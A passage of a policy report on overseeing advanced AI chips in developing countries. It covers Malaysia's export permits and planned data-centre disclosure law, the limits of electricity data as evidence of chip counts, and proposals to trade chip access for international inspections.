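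The Commerce Department stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the rule as "processing consultation", and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed part of the rule's legal basis.

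The 2024 proposal would have missed many data centres that matter most in developing countries. It covered American cloud companies and their resellers, so Microsoft would have had to identify its customers in Johor, but Speedmatrix and the South African operator near Nairobi probably would not. The November 2026 rule covers those local companies because it applies to the chips. But it leaves most customer information with operators and sellers, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required reports to the government on large training runs.

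### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia is the clearest example of a developing country trying to build its own oversight, starting with chips that leave the country. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry (MITI) began requiring a permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). Companies have to notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance.

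The legal order behind the announcement uses a section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act that covers goods an exporter knows or suspects will contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to dealings with people involved in such weapons. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter without such a suspicion doesn't have to notify anyone. This makes the order narrower than the announcement, but it is also broader because it applies to advanced AI chips from any country, not just American ones.

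The gap could matter in court, where a company caught sending H100s to a Chinese online retailer could argue that it had no reason to suspect a link to weapons. The ministry takes a broader view, and said in November 2026 that exporting these chips had required a permit since July 2025. Adding the chips to Malaysia's ordinary list of controlled goods would be safer than relying on that view alone, and the ministry was already considering this when it announced the permits.

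A permit application must also include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. For NVIDIA's chips, Malaysia is therefore mostly checking whether BIS has already approved the re-export. A company that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million), less than half the value of the 30 servers that customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026. Individuals can also be imprisoned for up to ten years.

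Importing chips into Malaysia still requires no permit, as the ministry confirmed in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The government can therefore know how many chips left legally without knowing how many came in. Customs declarations fill part of this gap. Reporters used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted NVIDIA technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, but those records don't show what happened to the shipments after they reached the importer.

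The Malaysian Investment Development Authority also has records of data-centre operators and their tenants. With these records, the ministry was able to say in November 2026 that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. In the Johor case, officials could have used such records to identify YTL and Speedmatrix, but not a company that rented computing power from Speedmatrix.

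Tenants also change, so a list made when the government approves a data centre can become badly out of date. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that it had given another cloud company 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia once meant for Megaspeed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. At the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that Cassava expects, this capacity is enough for about 27,000 GPUs.

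### The planned data-centre law

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has admitted that he lacks details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that this is understandable because operators never had to disclose such information before and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

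The planned law would require operators to disclose their GPU imports, their electricity use, where their sites are, and who the operators and "hyperscale customers" are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to monitor data centres throughout their working lives, not only when it approves them. Johari has also offered to give American officials information about particular sites if they ask.

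How much the reports reveal will depend largely on details that the government hasn't settled or published. If "hyperscale customers" means only the very largest, a Chinese company renting 800 H100s might never appear in the reports, even though it would exceed the American threshold. It is also unclear whether operators will have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites. If an operator reported 10,000 GPUs without serial numbers, an inspector would struggle to check whether the right ones were still there.

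Limiting the disclosure to GPUs under American export controls makes it easier for Malaysia to answer the US government's questions. But it is an odd choice if Malaysia also wants to know what computing power it has, because a data centre full of Huawei chips might not have to report any of them.

The bill isn't due in parliament until 2027. Until then, Tan wants operators to be able to report confidentially, so that officials can find the affected sites without exposing trade secrets. Data centres made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion, so the government has reason to satisfy the Americans without frightening off the operators' customers.

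### What electricity use can prove

Electricity use is attractive as evidence because the operator of a large data centre can't hide it and the power company already measures it. But converting megawatts into a number of chips is difficult. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so 10 megawatts used only for chips could run about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The B200s would have about 60 percent more total processing performance.

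Data centres also have to power processors, memory, network equipment and cooling. Sastry and colleagues' estimate for Amazon's cluster works out at more than 1.25 kilowatts per H100, excluding cooling. Cassava's plan works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included.

| Assumption | Power per GPU | GPUs on 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| H100, chip alone | 0.7 kW | 14,300 |
| B200, chip alone | 1 kW | 10,000 |
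| H100 with the rest of its server, no cooling | 1.25 kW | 8,000 |
| Cassava's planning figure, cooling included | 2.5 kW | 4,000 |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. An official who knew the chip model and the building's design could narrow the range considerably, but chips use less than their rated power when they aren't fully used.

This makes it almost impossible to detect that a small share of the chips is missing. Suppose a company has declared 10,000 H100s and secretly sold 1,000. At 1.25 kilowatts each, its maximum power use falls from 12.5 megawatts to 11.25. A company that still had all its chips but slightly fewer customers could use the same amount. Selling 9,000 would leave an obvious gap, but an honest site that hadn't finished installing its servers could have the same gap.

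A smuggler could also hide the loss of the 1,000 missing chips by wasting the 1.25 megawatts they would have used. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $1.1 million a year, while the chips are worth $31 million at roughly $31,000 each. Electricity records are useful for deciding which sites to inspect first, and they can show that a site is too small to run the chips it has declared, but they can't replace counting the chips.

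Power meters reveal even less about who is using the chips. Heim and colleagues cite studies in which software recognised types of computing job from power use alone, but a meter for a whole building records only the combined power use of many customers' jobs. A training run for Alibaba also uses the same amount of electricity as an identical one for a Malaysian university.

Malaysia also plans to charge operators for all the power they reserve, so a company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for 100. The main purpose is to stop companies from reserving power they won't need for years. The charge could also improve the evidence, because large gaps between reserved and used power would become rarer.

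### Do other countries keep a register?

No government publishes a complete list of the AI chips in its country. India has a partial list because it subsidises computing. IndiaAI knows how many GPUs companies have committed to its programme, how many it has assigned to projects and how many are running, and it publishes a list of the users it supports. The Indian government therefore knows much more about who uses these chips than Malaysia's government knows about who uses the chips in Malaysia. But the programme doesn't include chips that hyperscalers and private companies use for other customers.

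BIS may soon have the best list of new chips in Indonesia and Brazil. Suppliers have to apply to it for a licence or, if the recipient is American-owned, send it a monthly report. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that these reports must name any additional end users as well as the companies in the transaction. BIS could use them to build a partial register for all five countries covered by the new licences, although it would miss chips that arrived earlier. The Indonesian and Brazilian governments would have to ask BIS for the information or collect their own.

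Kenya has neither kind of record, because it has no subsidised pool like India's and suppliers there don't normally need an American licence. It could probably compile a basic register quite cheaply. The directory that Agbeyangi and Lukose cite lists only 19 data centres in the country, so officials could write to all of them once a year.

The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy consumption and data traffic, but not their AI chips. A similar threshold in Kenya would exempt most ordinary server rooms but cover the 1,000 H100s near Nairobi, which would need about 1.25 megawatts before cooling. If Kenya also required operators to report chip models, serial numbers and the names of customers renting more than a few hundred GPUs, it would have better information about its data centres than Malaysia has now.

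## Could access to chips be exchanged for oversight?

A register like this would reassure the United States more than it would help Kenya, so the Kenyan government could reasonably ask for something in return. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would give countries chips or computing power in exchange for accepting inspections, security standards or rules on AI. No such treaty exists yet. The case for one depends partly on whether spreading chips across more countries makes AI harder or easier to govern.

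### Does spreading chips make oversight harder?

Spreading chips across more data centres makes more work for inspectors. If a company keeps 100,000 chips at one site, a random check of 30 will probably reveal whether a tenth are missing. If the same chips are in 100 data centres of 1,000 each, inspectors need 100 visits and 3,000 checks to get the same assurance about every site. They could instead draw 30 chips at random from across all the sites, but if one site had sold its entire stock, the sample would have only a 26 percent chance of including a missing chip.

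Each new host country also has its own courts, police and laws. Sastry and colleagues warn that customers may prefer the cloud companies least able to monitor them, and that black-market chips in smaller countries could attract malicious users. A host government could seize a data centre in a dispute. A developer that runs its model in 30 countries must protect a copy from theft in each.

Supporters of wider supply reply that many countries will get computing power anyway, and that selling it with conditions gives the United States a say it would otherwise lack. American inspectors have no obvious way to get access to a data centre that runs on Huawei chips. Most critics of the Diffusion Rule thought its limits would push "swing states" towards other partners, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired But AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

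Chips spread to both the Gulf states and Malaysia, but on different terms. Licences for the Gulf usually barred Chinese users, while Malaysian companies needed no licence until November 2026 and came to serve many Chinese customers. This rough comparison suggests that the terms of sale matter more than the number of countries that get chips. But nobody outside the US government and the companies can tell how well the Gulf buyers have kept to their terms.

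The United States can demand strict conditions for a very large cluster, because Huawei could probably fill only small orders. It has less bargaining power over a small cluster, though a small cluster also needs less oversight.

### Chips in return for inspections

Two proposals describe in some detail how access to chips could be exchanged for oversight. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) wants the United States and its allies to start a group that most other countries could join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement" on who may import advanced chips.

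| | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| What a country promises | To regulate the most advanced AI and help keep dangerous systems from non-members | To regulate the largest training runs, with advance notice, security standards and safety tests |
| What it gets | A choice of benefits, such as cheap access to AI models, computing power to run them, training or cash | Permission to import advanced chips and a share in research and other benefits |
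| Who checks | International inspectors, other members and the intelligence services of powerful members | The new agency, with help from a chip register and random audits |
| What happens if it breaks the rules | Expulsion and loss of access to advanced hardware and software | Loss of the right to import advanced chips |

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, worries that a country could collect its benefits and then leave. Chips it already owned would keep working. Suppliers could reduce this risk by offering benefits such as access to a model or rented computing power, which they can later withdraw, but those are worth less to a country that wants independence. O'Keefe also acknowledges that nobody knows whether inspectors could check compliance at an acceptable cost, and that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

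Belfield's plan has a different problem for poor countries, because a country without a certified system for regulating the most advanced AI could not import any advanced chips. Kenya might therefore need laws, officials and an international certificate to supervise training runs far larger than any it could host. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, let alone a regulator. Belfield wants the domestic rules to affect only the very largest training runs. It would make sense to limit the import rule in the same way, so that countries could import a few hundred chips without certification.

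The United States has already tried something similar on its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Diffusion Rule as using chips to get other governments to adopt American technology standards and protections. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it was clear how many governments would give assurances in return for a higher cap.

Washington could also use chips to bargain for things unrelated to safety. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described a later draft rule that would have helped the Trump administration negotiate investments in the United States while it decided how many AI chips each country could have. The November 2026 rule has no country quotas. BIS will take a host government's cooperation into account, but it hasn't said how much cooperation is enough or what the government gets in return. That makes it hard for Malaysia or Brazil to treat the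 rule as an offer.

### What the nuclear treaty exchanged

Both proposals borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and agreed to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

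Some of this applies to chips. Inspectors can count chips and record their serial numbers, and chips come from even fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the sensitive goods watched by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single supplier.

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to "breakout time", the minimum time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar calculation is possible for AI. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years at top speed, so:

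breakout time = 3,200 years ÷ number of H100s

| Group of chips | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Just over the US threshold of November 2026 | 758 | 4.2 years |
| Cassava's Cape Town site, if all its chips were H100s | 2,000 | 1.6 years |
| National cap under the Diffusion Rule | 49,900 | 23 days |
| Tencent's cancelled lease, if all the chips were H100s | 100,000 | 12 days |

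Real training runs would take two or three times as long. On these figures, annual inspections of the Cape Town site could catch a run of this size before it finished, but the largest sites would need continuous monitoring. The comparison is loose because physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, while nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. Better algorithms also reduce that number, so an AI agency would have to keep revising its limits.

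Other differences make chips harder to control. Uranium is radioactive, which helps officials detect it at borders and lets inspectors check a country's declarations against physical measurements. Chips give off no radiation, so a chip in a suitcase can't be detected this way. Someone who steals a trained AI model can also run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium.

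Unlike uranium, chips can be used over the internet, so a Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia. An AI agency would therefore have to check users as well as stocks of chips. Private companies would hold most of the information it needed. If Kenya signed a chip treaty, the records for the 1,000 H100s near Nairobi would still belong to the chips' Irish owner and South African operator. Kenya could require both companies to cooperate, but it might need help from Ireland and South Africa to enforce this.

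Suppliers could benefit from the short life of chips. Unlike enriched uranium, which stays usable for a very long time, a chip loses much of its value within about five years, so a country that broke an agreement would soon fall behind without new supplies. This partly answers O'Keefe's worry about countries that take the chips and leave the agreement, though a few years could be long enough to do harm.

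The history of the NPT should also make governments cautious. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India never signed, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep weapons it denied to everyone else. A treaty that reserved the most advanced AI training for the United States and its allies could provoke the same objection from India, which plans more large data centres than most developing countries. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in developing countries think the nuclear system's benefit-sharing programmes fell short of its promises, and suggests that recipients should help design the benefits from the start.

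### Renting computing power instead of owning chips

A second kind of bargain would give countries computing power but leave the chips under someone else's control. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US exports programme to include cloud services run by American companies. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends basic security measures for packages that give a foreign country direct access to large amounts of computing power. For customers worried about sovereignty, it suggests putting the data centre in their country and using confidential computing, which keeps the cloud operator from reading their data.

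Conditions on cloud access are much easier to enforce than a promise about chips a country already owns, because the operator can close an account. But it can do so as easily in a trade dispute as after a safety violation, and confidential computing doesn't prevent that. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* reports. A government might accept this risk for university research but not for its tax records.

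Shared regional centres are a possible compromise. Twenty African countries with 100 GPUs each would need 20 buildings and 20 sets of inspections, while one centre with 2,000 GPUs would need one of each. The host country could still cut off its neighbours, so the members would need a treaty guaranteeing their shares of the computing power, and perhaps the kind of legal immunity that Estonia's data embassy has in Luxembourg.

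Several international proposals move partly in this direction, but none includes a stated number of chips or a system of inspections. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggested an AI centre and network that would help developing countries with skills and technology transfer and would be modelled on a UN network for climate technology. In September 2026 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, announced plans for a global AI hub with development banks and international organisations, and President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

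### What the United Nations has proposed

The most developed UN plan is a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and charities. The money would go first to countries with hardly any AI capacity and pay for skills, data and models as well as computing power. The UN recommends a small amount of local computing power for these countries, supplemented by cloud services. Companies could also donate cloud credits, and a network of national centres would help share resources.

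Even $3 billion would not buy much hardware for each country. The UN counts 92 countries as particularly vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. Divided equally, the fund would give each about $33 million. If a quarter of that went on chips at $60,000 each, including infrastructure, each country would get about 136 GPUs. That could help universities and ministries run and adapt existing models, but it is far below the American threshold of 758 H100s. Such small clusters would hardly justify an international inspectorate, and the UN doesn't propose one. It would instead tie some payments to results, such as training people or writing a national AI strategy.

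In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund to support developing countries (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). Raising the money may be difficult. One idea is for technology companies to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. The UN compares this to a charge on airline tickets that took almost 20 years to raise over $2.5 billion for global health.

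The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, did not create the fund. The UN intended the meeting for discussion rather than to produce a treaty, according to iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Any bargain would have to deal with this difference. The meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this could strengthen the position of smaller countries but can't counter American and Chinese dominance.

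Ten days later Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Berker (2026), in *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). In September he was still calling for governments to create it (dpa-AFX (2026), in *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*). The UN also launched a commission in July to expand access to AI. The commission has members from NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but no regulatory power (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

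On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing system and basic requirements for oversight. His term ends at the new year, so his successor will have to pursue the idea, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

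The fund would therefore not inspect the computing power it provides, and the framework would not offer chips in return for oversight. Joining the two could give poorer countries a reason to accept the framework and donors worried about safety a reason to pay. But American companies design most of the chips, and the US government opposes international control. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). For now, countries willing to accept oversight in exchange for American chips would probably have to negotiate directly with the US government.

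### What governments in developing countries want

Many developing countries object to having little say in the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September that they could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or just receive standards that others had written. Her country has a stake in this because BIS would normally refuse a licence to send advanced chips there. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned of dependence on foreign technology and rules, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

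The American rules are an example of what they object to. BIS's November rule took effect before the public had commented, and Malaysia had to ask Washington to explain it. A negotiated agreement could impose equally strict checks, but the host government would know the terms in advance and could ask for something in return.

Developing countries may also want to inspect for different things than the United States does. The 55-member African Union adopted a non-binding AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the strategy's list of risks includes electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres using up water supplies, unemployment, unequal access to AI and the loss of local knowledge. American officials mainly want to know whether a data centre has Chinese customers. An agreement to inspect only for those customers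 would address few of the African Union's concerns.

Countries that demand a voice can still support oversight. In September, Finland and Norway led a call for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards for the most advanced AI and help verify compliance. Leaders or senior officials from Kenya and South Africa were among those who endorsed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call also included access to expertise and trusted testing for countries in every region.

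### Does hosting data centres bring leverage?

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that developing countries could have real influence over catastrophic risks from AI. If companies train very capable models in India or Brazil, those countries' laws will apply to the data centres. The paper predicted that cheap land and governments eager for investment would attract large sites. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India. The paper also cites past negotiations on climate change and drug patents, in which developing countries influenced the rules without leading the industries concerned.

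Abungu and colleagues concede that AI companies have usually trained their largest models close to home, but argue that they could train them elsewhere because training doesn't have to happen near users. Tencent's planned lease in South-East Asia partly supports this argument. It also shows the limits of a host country's power, because pressure from American officials ended the plan.

A more basic objection is that most developing countries have too little computing power to bargain with. iTnews reports that, according to the UN scientific panel, all countries outside the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need a 5-gigawatt data centre, as much power as all of India's announced gigawatt-scale projects combined. Kenya was in an even weaker position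 when Microsoft asked it to guarantee payments, because the company could build elsewhere.

This objection is convincing about Kenya's ability to hold up the development of advanced AI, but less so about export controls, which a country can undermine with much less computing power. A Chinese company could, for instance, split its rentals among small operators in countries that do little to check who is renting. The United States can threaten those countries' supply of new chips, but it needs local customs officers, company registers and police to find out what is happening to the chips already there. A small host country can offer that cooperation even if it has little else to trade.

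Malaysia probably has the most to offer, because it has large data centres, many Chinese customers and records that American investigators want. Yet its trade minister quickly told operators to follow the November rule, without obtaining easier licences in return. Malaysia would have a stronger position if it negotiated jointly with Indonesia and Thailand, which face the same licence requirement. That would be difficult, because the three countries compete for data centres, and any of them could accept weaker terms to draw investment away from the others.
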